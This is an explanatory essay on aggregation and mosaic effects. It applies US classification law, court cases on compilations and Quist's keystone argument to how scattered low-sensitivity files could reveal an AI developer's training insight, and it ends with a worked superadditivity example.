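# Aggregation and mosaic effects: when low-sensitivity AI research assets are combined

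## What is being combined, and what could it reveal?

An aggregation effect, or mosaic effect, occurs when a set of items reveals something sensitive that no item in the set reveals alone. Governments have worried about this for decades when deciding what to classify, and companies that build AI systems now face a similar problem. The know-how behind a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) is spread across thousands of files, messages and memories, most of which seem too unimportant to protect.

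Suppose a developer called Larkfield trains language models and sells them mostly to law firms. It advertises for an engineer to join its Heron team, and applicants should know proof assistants, which are programs that check a mathematical proof line by line. Many AI companies hire such people. A contractor keeps a copy of a cluster configuration, the file that allocates a data centre's processors to jobs. It shows that a job named Heron uses three quarters of its processors to generate text and one quarter to update the model. That split suggests reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces whatever scored well. Most large developers do some of that. An evaluation log in a shared folder lists the scores of successive Heron versions on contract review. The scores rise from week to week, which is normal for a successful training run.

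The name Heron links the three. Larkfield appears to be training its model by reinforcement learning on proofs that a machine can grade, and the model appears to be getting better at contracts. A rival that had never considered using proofs to improve legal work now has a reason to try it. The advertisement shows that the task is proofs, the configuration shows that Larkfield is not just training the model on more mathematical text, and the log suggests that the training helps with legal work. The conclusion is still a guess, since the Heron team could be doing two unrelated things, but a good guess can save a rival months of experiments.

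### Assets, tiers and two kinds of aggregation

An asset is anything a developer holds that could be useful to a rival, whether a file, a dataset, a log, a document or a person's knowledge. A tier is a level of protection with its own rules on access and handling. Upgrading an asset means moving it to a stricter tier. Any scheme that assesses assets one at a time would put all three Larkfield assets in a low tier. US classification rules also use the word "compilation", which means only a set of existing items gathered into one body. A compilation may or may not produce an aggregation effect.

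The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* (2023), written for security advisers, distinguishes aggregation through association or links from aggregation through volume alone. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues drew the same distinction in the 1990s in *NCSC Technical Report 005*, written for designers of secure government databases, and their examples are still the clearest.

Association is an aggregation effect that comes from linking different facts. The names of companies and government agencies are public, but which company works for which agency may be secret. Larkfield's problem is of this kind. A quantity effect comes from holding many items of one kind. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues add a less familiar example, the record of faults on a communications network. An attacker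 who knows of one or two broken circuits can do little, but the full list may show that the network currently depends on a single link. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) describes the general pattern, in which releasing a limited part of an information resource often poses no risk but releasing a large enough part might.

An AI developer's closest equivalent to the telephone book is probably its records of failed experiments. The log of one failed run is nearly useless to a rival, but two years of such logs would show it which ideas to skip, something it cannot learn from the literature. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that publishes open models, points out that research reports show only what worked and leave out the debugging and failed training runs.

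In the database literature, Ashby and colleagues distinguish direct disclosure, in which someone sees the secret itself, from inference, in which someone deduces it, as Larkfield's rival did, usually with less than full confidence.

"Mosaic theory" is also a term in securities analysis, where it means lawfully building an investment view from public information and non-public facts too minor to count as inside information. In US Fourth Amendment law, it is the argument that prolonged surveillance can amount to a search even if each separate observation would not. Neither meaning concerns what an organisation should keep secret about its own work.

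### What goes into a training recipe

A training recipe is the combination of methods, settings and data choices that a developer uses to train a model. Commercial developers rarely publish a whole recipe, but some open projects do, and their releases give a fair idea of how many pieces a recipe has. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release that includes a saved copy of the model from every major stage of training, along with the configurations, data mixtures, training code and evaluation methods.

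The architecture is the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how it keeps track of word order. The contents list of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* treats these as separate decisions and recommends testing changes in small trial runs before committing to a big one.

Another asset is the data mixture, meaning which kinds of text a model is trained on and in what proportions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes trials of four mixtures for a late stage of training, in runs of 10 billion tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word). Three improved the model substantially, but only one, a balanced mixture with extra code, improved it on every benchmark, and the team used that one for a run of 150 billion tokens. Anyone who sees the final proportions learns the result without running the four trials. According to the *International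 AI Safety Report 2026*, companies usually limit what they share about their training data, partly to protect intellectual property and security, though withholding details can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the model after each batch of text. Its settings for Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, a small open model, form a short list that includes batches of 2.36 million tokens, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0002, a warm-up of 2,000 steps, and a linear fall in that rate to zero over the last tenth of the run. Several of the remaining settings are defaults that many projects share, so a rival would learn little from them.

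Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *Rufus-Air* (2026) sets out eight stages of post-training in order, in enough detail for a team with tens of servers to follow. It notes that developers often describe this part of their work only in a system card, the summary document released with a model. A reader can also use a single stage of the Rufus-Air recipe on its own, so part of a recipe can be valuable without the rest.

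The last item is infrastructure, meaning the number of processors, how the work is divided among them, and the numerical precision of the calculations. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 Nvidia H100 processors for 24 days, or about 221,000 processor-hours.

Infrastructure settings look like plumbing, but they can give away other parts of the recipe. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, reports a run on 64 processors, each handling 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time, for 100,000 steps. From those four numbers anyone can work out the batch size and the total amount of training text:

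64 × 8 × 4,096 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

2,097,152 × 100,000 ≈ 210 billion tokens

The paper states both results openly. If it had not, a reader could have calculated them from the number of processors on an invoice, the sequence settings in a configuration file and the step count in a log. The calculation assumes that each processor handles one such group of sequences per step. Many training runs use several, and an outsider who didn't know that setting would get a batch size too small by a factor of two, four or more.

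The table lists some ordinary assets, with what each can disclose by itself and what it leaves out.

| Asset | What it can disclose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method that worked, its results, often the main settings | Failed attempts, debugging, anything the developer chose to withhold |
| Configuration file | Exact settings, such as batch size, learning rate, processor count and precision | The reasons for the settings, and whether the run succeeded |
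| Training or evaluation log | Step counts, scores, crashes, the pace of improvement | Usually the data and the method behind the numbers |
| Job advertisement | Skills, tools and team names; sometimes a new line of work | Any setting or result, and whether the work has begun |
| Code fragment | How one component works, and the names of others that it calls | The rest of the pipeline, the data, values that users supply at run time |
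| Invoice | Supplier, quantity and date, and so the rough scale of a purchase | What the hardware or data was for |
| Tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens) | Its vocabulary, with hints about the languages and kinds of text in the sample behind it | The proportions of the main training data, and every later stage |

The middle column shows the most a reader could learn, and actual readers may learn much less. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines what outsiders can infer from an organisation's public footprint (its job postings, filings, product pages and conference talks). Al Ameen observes that nobody used to read all of this material together, and that language models now make it easy to do so. He put 128 questions about sixteen synthetic firms to six automated readers, four of them language models, and none of the six ever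 answered 56 of the questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer would have earned most of each reader's score. The firms were artificial and the study wasn't specific to AI developers, so the numbers won't transfer directly, but they are a reason to doubt that every advertisement reveals something sensitive.

Developers also share some assets on purpose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts the non-public information that outside safety testers might receive into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. The paper acknowledges that disclosing training data adds to security and intellectual-property risks, as does disclosing sensitive deployment settings if they then leak. A developer can therefore end up giving one outside tester several of the assets in the table.

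### RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight

Developers have no reason to protect every part of a recipe equally. The fullest attempt to identify which parts deserve protection is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, a US research organisation. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems significantly better in some way developers care about, such as efficiency, task performance or ease of deployment. These insights can concern training, post-training, or running a finished model faster or better.

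The definition excludes model weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model), raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a company has packaged it in a proprietary implementation. A new way of filtering text is therefore an insight, but the text itself is not. Larkfield's learning rate is part of its recipe and is probably not an insight either, whereas the finding that practice on proofs improves contract review would be one. An asset can help expose an insight without containing one, as Larkfield's job advertisement does.

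Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to secure. The first is size, and smaller insights are harder to secure because one person can memorise a short idea and leave with it. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight resides, such as source code, a slide deck or someone's head, and it determines which kinds of theft could work. Observability is whether outsiders can detect the insight from the system's behaviour or other external signals. Two further properties affect what an insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before the field moves on or someone else discovers it independently.

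Larkfield's insight does badly on most of these. It fits in one sentence, it would probably work on other companies' models, and the Heron team and its managers all have to know it. Its one natural defence is low observability, since a law firm using the product cannot tell that proofs lay behind the improvement, but the three stray assets remove that defence.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which someone could explain in a casual conversation. This is expert judgement, drawn from a literature scan and work with 20 specialists, most of them in security and only one in AI research, rather than from a count of actual thefts. Anyone who has read the original transformer paper can, however, check whether the idea is that compact.

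### Why an insight is harder to label than a weight file

Weights are a very large file, but a security team can list every copy, record who may open each one, and label it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rule from an earlier RAND report on weights, that they should be kept on servers and never on local devices such as laptops. They consider it extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate insights that completely.

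Weights and insights also differ in what a thief gains. Anyone with the machines to run stolen weights can use them immediately. Using a stolen insight takes enough computing power, data and engineering talent to build it into a model, but someone with those resources can use it in multiple models. The categories overlap a little, because access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

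The first difficulty is listing the copies of an insight. A training recipe can exist at the same time as code, as internal documentation and as the knowledge of the people who developed it. A thief can go after any of the three, though each is likely to be incomplete, because code seldom records why the team made a choice, documents fall behind the code, and people forget numbers. Every conversation about the recipe makes another partial copy that no inventory will include. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that someone could pass on many key algorithmic secrets in a short conversation. But he also thinks that probably only dozens of people at a given company truly need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, and a company can list and vet that many. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect many techniques to circulate more widely, because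 engineers and other staff must know them to apply them. Both views could be right, since some insights may need to be shared more widely than others.

Even with a complete list, someone would still have to label the assets, and whoever labels an asset normally sees only that asset. Larkfield's recruiter knows that the Heron team wants somebody familiar with proof assistants. She has probably never opened the evaluation log, and the engineer who saved the log had no reason to read the advertisement. Each could correctly label their own item low-sensitivity and still leave the combination exposed. To catch this, someone at Larkfield would have to read the advertisement, the configuration and the log together, already knowing what the Heron team had found.

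## How does government classification treat compilations of unclassified items?

US classification rules have a provision for cases like Larkfield's. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal.

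An official needs original classification authority to decide for the first time that something is secret. The information must belong to the US government, come from work by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources, or scientific matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage they reasonably expect from disclosure. To classify a collection, someone must therefore name the relationship it reveals and explain the harm, even if the collection is more interesting than its parts.

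The condition about individual items determines whether an official should classify the compilation or a single item. Suppose an unclassified delivery note gives the address where a component went, and an unclassified manual shows that only one type of missile uses that component. Together they reveal where the missiles are, which neither does alone, so an official could classify a file that holds both. If the delivery note also named the missile, the manual would add nothing, and the official should classify the note instead.

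This wording suits association effects better than quantity effects. An official can easily name the relationship that the missile file reveals but would find it harder to name one for a telephone directory, though they could point to the agency's size or the way it divides its staff. The provision is among the order's limits on classification, alongside a ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Under another section, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need.

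### Who may decide that a compilation is secret

The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification across the government. In August 2026, in the office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), ISOO director Michael Thomas described the order as the source of the current rules. The implementing regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), bind every agency that handles classified information.

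Those regulations distinguish between two kinds of classifier. An original classifier decides that a fact is secret. A derivative classifier applies that decision to new documents, usually by consulting a classification guide, which lists the facts to protect. Classification by compilation is normally derivative work. An employee who sees that a set of unclassified items reveals a fact already in the guide can mark the set accordingly, but a suspicion that the combination is sensitive is not enough. If the set reveals something new, the employee must refer it to an original classifier.

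A document normally takes the highest classification of any paragraph in it, so one Secret paragraph makes the whole document Secret, and a document with only unclassified paragraphs is unclassified. Compilations are an exception because the whole can have a higher classification than any of its parts. Under the regulations, though, agencies mark a web page according to its own content, regardless of the pages it links to.

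Databases are harder to mark because the right marking may depend on the query. If an agency has no mechanism for determining the marking of each result, it must by default mark the result at the highest level of any information in the database and warn users not to use it as a basis for classifying other documents. This default protects a few secret records stored among ordinary ones, but not a database whose records are all unclassified and sensitive only in combination, because the highest level there is still "unclassified".

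Agencies have added their own versions. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991), a report by a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, quotes guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civil nuclear regulator. The guidance treats compilations of unclassified information as generally unclassified unless compiling them adds some further factor. That factor could be, for example, the fact that the information is complete for its purpose, which no single entry shows, or the fact that it represents an official evaluation.

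### How the rule developed

US officials disagreed about compilations well before any president put the current test into an executive order. In a 1950 letter, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, told a contractor to give a whole file of Secret documents Top Secret protection if someone could combine them to calculate Top Secret information accurately. Quist, who reproduces the letter, considers this an improper use of classification.

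By 1958 the commission had changed its approach. Its monthly bulletin for classifiers stated that a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified. If a subject as a whole was secret, some of its data had to be secret too. This was an early form of the keystone principle. The contractor's filing cabinet no longer needed a higher classification than the documents in it, but officials had to identify which documents to upgrade.

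A 1959 commission bulletin described association and quantity effects in almost the same terms that database researchers used decades later. For association, the commission told classifiers to protect whatever connected technical data with a particular programme. For quantity effects, as in shipping or production records, it told them to classify enough individual records at the higher level that nobody could assemble a revealing number at the lower one.

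Suppose a plant keeps 52 weekly shipping records, and any 40 of them would reveal its annual output. At most 39 can stay at the lower level, so classifiers must upgrade at least 13. The method assumes that an adversary can learn much less from 39 records than from 40. That assumption is false if the plant ships about the same amount every week, because a handful of records would then be enough for a decent estimate.

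The Defense Department was meanwhile classifying compilations without classifying their parts. The Secretary of Defense asked a committee of four retired senior officers, led by Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, to examine how the department handled secrets. In 1956 the committee criticised its treatment of compilations as an example of an "attempt to do the impossible", because the department was trying to hold back information that it could no longer keep from anyone.

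According to *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a later chapter version of Quist's report, the Defense Department's 1982 security regulation treated compilations of unclassified items as normally unclassified, but still let officials classify one in unusual circumstances if the combination provided an "added factor". Quist offers a partial explanation for why the department kept this rule. It marked each paragraph of a document separately, so a classifier could easily overlook the connections between paragraphs and then need a compilation rule to correct the mistake. The Department of Energy, which took over the nuclear work, did not mark paragraphs in its nuclear documents. Quist admits that this explanation is oversimplified, but Larkfield's item-by-item labelling also makes it easy to overlook connections.

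Presidents have rewritten the general rules many times. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* lists twenty executive orders on classified information between 1940 and 2010. President Carter's 1978 order prohibited classifying a reference to a secret document if the reference itself disclosed nothing secret, which seemed to protect lists of unclassified titles from classification. President Reagan's 1982 order dropped that provision and allowed officials to judge the harm from disclosing information "either by itself or in the context of other information". Some officials thought the new phrase allowed them to classify compilations, but Quist read it as covering only associations between facts.

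President George W. Bush's 2003 order already contained the present test, word for word. In July 2008, because of the volume of data the Navy now stored and sent over its networks, the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions telling Navy classifiers to consider compilation whenever they updated their guides. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instructions, warned that classification by compilation is open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

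### What the courts have accepted

Most of the case law comes from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency refuses. The act exempts properly classified records. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* distinguishes two arguments that agencies make under this exemption. In a compilation argument, an agency claims that the government's own unclassified items reveal something when put together. In a mosaic argument, it claims that someone could combine a government record with public information to harmful effect. Larkfield has reason to worry about both, since its advertisement is public and its other two assets are not.

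The mosaic argument owes much to *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, planned to write a book about the agency, and the government sought an order making him submit his work for review first. A federal appeals court upheld the order for classified material that was not already public. The judges also gave a practical reason for staying out of classification decisions: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone who knows the surrounding facts.

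That sentence appeared again in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a suit by opponents of the Vietnam War over government surveillance of their communications. The appeals court in Washington allowed the National Security Agency to refuse to confirm whether it had intercepted them. The court described modern intelligence gathering as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

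The Supreme Court quoted the same sentence from *Halkin* in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the CIA withhold both, because a knowledgeable observer who learned an institution's name could often work out who had done the research there. It relied on a statute protecting intelligence sources rather than the classification order. None of these three cases involved a compiled list, but they established that a judge should be slow to call a single fact harmless.

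A dispute over lists of titles tested the compilation argument more directly. The Defense Department published a *Technical Abstract Bulletin* about its research reports, with indexes of their titles. The titles were unclassified, even for classified reports, and for several years so were the indexes. The department then began classifying the indexes, arguing that a full set of titles showed where military research was heading. In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a federal judge ordered it to release every unclassified entry. Since all the titles were unclassified, the department released the whole document. The judge did not decide whether the department had been wrong to classify the compilation.

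The National Security Council did better in *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978). The requester wanted the number and titles of two series of policy memoranda issued since 20 January 1969, and later asked for just the unclassified titles. The council argued that even the unclassified titles, taken together, would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the United States and how its government reacted to events. The judge agreed that the council could withhold the list, but left open a future request for an existing or later document that gave the unclassified titles in scrambled order and edited form. Much of the sensitive information seems to have been in the order of the titles, which revealed the timing of American concerns.

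The research bulletins came back to court in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987). A trial judge had accepted the department's compilation argument without a trial. The appeals court accepted the argument in principle but set the judgment aside and sent the case back for findings of fact, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in a public library. By then the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of the information. The committee asked for the old bulletins with the same omissions, and the trial judge refused.

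*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) shows the main weakness of classifying a set but not its parts. A newspaper reporter requested the Army's readiness ratings in four areas for all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge rejected the argument that compiling the ratings justified classifying them and ordered the full set released, observing that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such requests early and stopped supplying the ratings.

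The appeals court reversed. It accepted sworn statements from three generals that the Army had always treated the requested information as classified, and it agreed that compiling the information added to its sensitivity. Immediately after first refusing the reporter, the Army had rewritten the regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, which was consistent with the trial judge's point and close to what the commission's 1959 bulletin would have recommended.

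Some later cases involve quite small pieces of information. In 2011 a federal judge accepted that case numbers with a geographical prefix could help a hostile analyst build a partial picture of an intelligence activity. In 2017 another accepted the State Department's claim that an expert could predict with some confidence which country belonged in a gap in an alphabetical list.

### Why judges defer, and whether a mosaic claim can fail

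Judges generally ask only whether an agency's explanation is logical and plausible. The appeals court in Washington has held that an agency needs little proof beyond a plausible assertion that it classified the information properly. As the Department of Justice explains, courts defer because the stakes are high and because officials can see "the whole picture" while a judge sees a few documents. Judges also give little weight to other people's opinions about the harm disclosure would cause. One judge rejected the view of a former ambassador who had written some of the requested records.

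The mosaic argument strengthens this deference. A judge can often tell whether a document names a spy, but can't tell whether a case number would help an adversary without knowing which other pieces the adversary holds, and only the agency has any idea what those are. One court has added that the exemption can apply even if the combined result is not self-evident.

The legal scholar David Pozen has criticised mosaic claims as hard to falsify. If an agency withholds a record, nobody learns whether releasing it would have done any harm. Even if the agency releases the record and no harm is visible, an adversary may still have used it quietly. A requester can't rebut the agency by showing that the record looks harmless, because the agency's argument is that harmless-looking records can do harm when combined.

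In the case law presented in the Department of Justice's guide, the government answers that any prediction of harm is partly speculative, and that demanding proof of actual damage would mean waiting until the damage was done. The agency's word is not always final. Judges can require an itemised list of the withheld records and sworn statements about them, and in some cases they read the records in private. In 1987, an appeals court faulted a trial judge for deferring too readily to the agency over information more than thirty-five years old. In a 2018 case about detainees at Guantánamo Bay, the judge found that harm was likely from releasing some records but not others.

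This answers the charge that agencies can withhold whatever they like better than it answers Pozen's, because a judge who reads the record in private still doesn't have the rest of the mosaic. But some mosaic claims are much easier to test than others. The appeals court in the *American Friends* case asked a question that a clerk could check in a library. The State Department's claim about the alphabetical list would also be easy to test, by giving the list to an analyst who had only public sources and seeing whether they named the right country. An agency's claim could be shown to be wrong if the agency identifies the pieces, the hidden fact and the inference between them, but not if it claims only that a record might help somebody.

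The government won these cases under a low standard of proof. Its victories show that judges found the danger plausible, but they are poor evidence of how often adversaries actually combine such pieces, because no agency had to show that one had.

### Classification by software

The volume of data that worried the Navy in 2008 has kept growing, and the Pentagon is now testing software to help classify it. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memorandum of 5 October 2026 in which Feinberg, the deputy head of the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Defense Department), ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME. The Department of the Air Force developed this set of AI-aided tools, and a limited version is due within 180 days of the memorandum. In late November, Federal News Network's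 *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the department was rolling out a system to help manage its growing volume of classified material.

ACME is mainly meant to replace slow, inconsistent manual work. An Air Force notice in August referred to high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, calls over-classification "rampant" across the government. If the pilot meets its goals, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for all original classification decisions.

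Such a reference could help with compilations, because a derivative classifier has to match a combination to an existing decision, and software can search thousands of decisions quickly. The software would also have to compare each document with others that the classifier has never opened, and original classifiers would have to record sensitive combinations as well as sensitive facts. The reference would create a new risk, because a complete, searchable record of what the Pentagon considers secret, and why, would itself be a compilation worth stealing.

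### What a private company lacks

Larkfield cannot use section 1.7(e), because the order covers only information that the US government owns, commissions or controls. The training recipe falls outside that scope unless Larkfield is working for the government. According to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a voluntary framework for developers to cooperate. That order also rules out mandatory licensing. The government can therefore keep its own measurements of a model secret, but the developer still has to protect the recipe.

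Most obviously, a company lacks the legal force behind classification. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal law makes it a crime to gather or pass on certain defence information, to disclose classified information about codes, or to expose covert agents, and some of these offences can carry the death penalty. Larkfield has contracts and trade secret law, which recognises something close to an aggregation effect. According to the chapter version of Quist's report, a company can hold a trade secret in a unique combination of publicly known components if the combination gives it a competitive advantage. That would help Larkfield against a contractor who sold the cluster configuration, but not against a rival that read the advertisement and guessed correctly, because the law doesn't forbid working something out from public information.

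Larkfield has no system of government clearances either. The Department of Energy could rely on two grades of clearance for nuclear information, one of which allowed access to Confidential material but not to Secret. A company can check its employees' backgrounds and restrict who opens which folder, but it can't call on government investigators in the same way. Its decisions about whom to trust also don't bind its suppliers or an employee's next employer.

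Larkfield also cannot expect a court to take its word. Judges defer to agencies because they regard national security as the executive branch's responsibility, and that reasoning does not apply to a company that sells software to lawyers. If Larkfield sued over a combination of harmless-looking files, it would have to show that the combination was secret and valuable, and a plausible assertion from three of its vice-presidents would not be enough.

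In other respects a company is freer than an agency. The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to request Larkfield's files, and its managers can restrict a file without first describing the damage that disclosure would cause. Larkfield can also keep information secret for as long as it is able to, while government secrets normally have an expiry date, often ten years away and at most twenty-five for most kinds of information.

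Larkfield could also copy the government's division of work, in which a few people with authority list the facts to protect and everyone else checks their own items against the list. Federal guides must state precisely which information needs protection, so Larkfield's guide would need an entry for the finding that practice on proofs improves contract review. The recruiter who consulted the guide before posting her advertisement would then learn the finding from it. The Department of Energy ran into the same difficulty. Quist could not cite the guides containing the department's rule against splitting a secret into unclassified parts, because all of them were either classified or for official use only.

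## Can a set be sensitive when none of its parts is?

Under the Department of Energy's keystone principle, a secret may not be split into unclassified parts. If a whole is classified, at least one of its parts must be classified too. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist built a general argument on this principle, concluding that a compilation should stay unclassified if all its components, including their context, are unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance.

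Quist imagines a classified photograph cut into jigsaw pieces. If officials release every piece, anyone can reassemble the photograph, so they have to hold back one or more key pieces. Quist concludes that if every piece really is harmless, the whole photograph is too.

### Quist's case against classifying compilations

An agency that leaves items unprotected has accepted that an adversary may obtain them. The adversary can then make the same compilation, so a Secret stamp on the agency's own copy adds expense without protecting the information. Quist also worried about the stamp's credibility, since staff who see it on information that anyone could assemble have less reason to respect it elsewhere.

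Quist knew that compilations sometimes reveal secrets. When one does, he says, whoever wrote the classification guide probably made a mistake. The writer should assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and already knows all the related information the government has released. If such a reader could infer a secret from a set of items, the writer should classify one or more of them. Quist applies this to the Defense Department's research bulletins. If the direction of military research was secret and the titles revealed it, the department should have classified one or more of the titles.

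Quist's legal argument is weaker. He argued that the executive order then in force could not cover items left unmarked and unlocked, because the government does not control them. But government ownership was enough under the order, however carelessly officials stored the information.

He also argued that a compilation of unclassified items cannot cause damage. The order defined classified information by the damage that its release could cause, so by his reasoning releasing an unclassified item causes none, and the total for any number of such items is still zero.

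### How far his rule reaches

Quist's "no" is narrower than it seems, because he excludes associations. He accepts that an unclassified fact can become classified when someone links it to certain other facts, and regards this as long settled. His rule therefore doesn't cover Larkfield's three assets, which the name Heron links. He has in mind compilations that a clerk could produce, such as a township map drawn from public land records, a table of road distances between cities, or a list of one agency's report titles for a year.

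He also makes an exception for compilations to which an expert adds substance. For the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*, experts chose the reliable measurements from those published. A review article adds critical comments to the work it covers. Such a compilation should be classified if the added material is secret in itself, or if the old and new material are secret in association. Suppose a Larkfield engineer keeps a list of forty published papers on filtering training data and ticks the three methods that worked on a large model. The ticks add the result of months of testing to the public list.

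The line between a clerk's work and an expert's is less clear in practice. Quist counts the National Security Council's list of memoranda as a compilation with added substance because it gave the titles in date order, along with the dates. But putting titles in date order takes no expertise, and the dates were presumably already on the memoranda. Quist's later chapter version, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, also treats putting names in alphabetical order as adding nothing.

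Quist rejected a further exception for compilations that take a lot of work but no expertise. Governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could obtain for itself, simply to make the adversary spend the effort, and Quist mentions a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years. He would not extend this practice to clerical effort. A company has more reason to protect compilations that take only clerical effort, because its lead is often a few months and a rival can lose that much time collecting and sorting the material.

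Other classifiers disagreed with the rule. They held that a compilation can reveal a secret even though no item in it does, and that officials should then classify the compilation. A small example shows what is right in each view. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. One sheet of paper has a randomly chosen digit, say 4, and a second sheet has the digit to add to it, 3. (If the random digit had been 9, the second sheet would have 8, and the reader would drop the ten from 17.) Someone who finds only one sheet learns nothing about the secret, because all ten digits remain equally likely, but anyone with both sheets can add the digits and get the secret without an expert's help.

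So the opposing classifiers are right that a set can reveal what its parts do not. Quist is right that the remedy is to lock up either sheet, since stamping "Secret" on a folder containing copies of both does not protect the secret. But neither sheet was initially the key piece. The first sheet released is harmless, but its release makes the other as sensitive as the secret. Two officials who each held one sheet and assumed the other was locked away would both release theirs, and each could defend the decision.

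### Do harmless items add up to nothing?

The zero-sum argument is easier to test with some notation. Let S be a set of assets, and let v(S) be what the set is worth to a rival who obtains everything in it and nothing else. An empty set is worth nothing. Quist's argument assumes that value is additive, meaning that for two sets A and B with no items in common,

v(A and B together) = v(A) + v(B)

If that holds and each item is worth zero, every set is worth zero. It also works if combining items makes them worth less than their sum. Quist gives an example of that himself, a list of 100 access codes for the same computer, which would do little more damage in the wrong hands than a single code. He doesn't consider the opposite possibility, which is called superadditivity:

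v(A and B together) > v(A) + v(B)

The values of the two sheets of paper are superadditive, since each sheet is worth nothing alone and the pair is worth as much as the secret. When values are superadditive, we can't infer what a set is worth from the fact that each part is worth zero.

The assumption that each item has zero sensitivity is also doubtful. For Quist, it follows from the definition of "unclassified", but a company's lowest tier contains items whose loss would do a little harm, though too little to justify restricting them. If losing each one does a hundredth of a unit of damage, losing 10,000 of them does 100 units by simple addition.

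In a footnote, Quist admits a further gap. Suppose officials weigh the damage from releasing an item against the benefit, and each of ten items would do 1 unit of damage and bring 2 units of benefit. Judged one at a time, all ten should be released. But if they all bring the same benefit, which counts only once, releasing them together does 10 units of damage for 2 of benefit. He notes that his other arguments do not depend on this one.

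### A recipe with four choices

A simplified training recipe shows where superadditivity could come from. Suppose that a recipe involves four choices, with 16 possible data mixtures, 8 learning-rate schedules, 4 architectures and 8 ways of ordering the stages of post-training. That gives

16 × 8 × 4 × 8 = 4,096 combinations

Only one combination works well. A rival knows all the options but not which to pick, and it can do at most 100 trial runs, each of which shows clearly whether one combination works well.

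| What the rival has learned | Combinations left | Can 100 runs cover them? | Chance of success in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,096 | No | 2% |
| Data mixture | 256 | No | 39% |
| Schedule, or post-training order | 512 | No | 20% |
| Architecture | 1,024 | No | 10% |
| Data mixture, and schedule or post-training order | 32 | Yes | 100% |
| Data mixture and architecture | 64 | Yes | 100% |
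| Schedule and post-training order | 64 | Yes | 100% |
| Architecture, and schedule or post-training order | 128 | No | 78% |
| Any three choices | 4 to 16 | Yes | 100% |

Suppose a set of choices is worth 1 if it brings the search within the rival's budget and 0 if it doesn't. Each choice alone is worth 0, because even the data mixture leaves 256 combinations, which is too many for the rival to search. The data mixture and the schedule together are worth 1 because they leave only 32, while the architecture and the schedule are worth 0 because they leave 128. Four of the six possible pairs are worth 1, but a company that labelled its four choices separately would find nothing to protect.

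In the last column, a rival that knows only the data mixture has a 39 per cent chance of finding the recipe, compared with 2 per cent for a rival that knows nothing. Few security managers would call the data mixture harmless on those figures. The pairs are still superadditive when scored by chance of success. The data mixture alone adds 37 percentage points and the schedule alone adds 17, but together they add 98. So the aggregation effect is real in this example, but the claim that no part is sensitive depends on scoring a near miss as zero.

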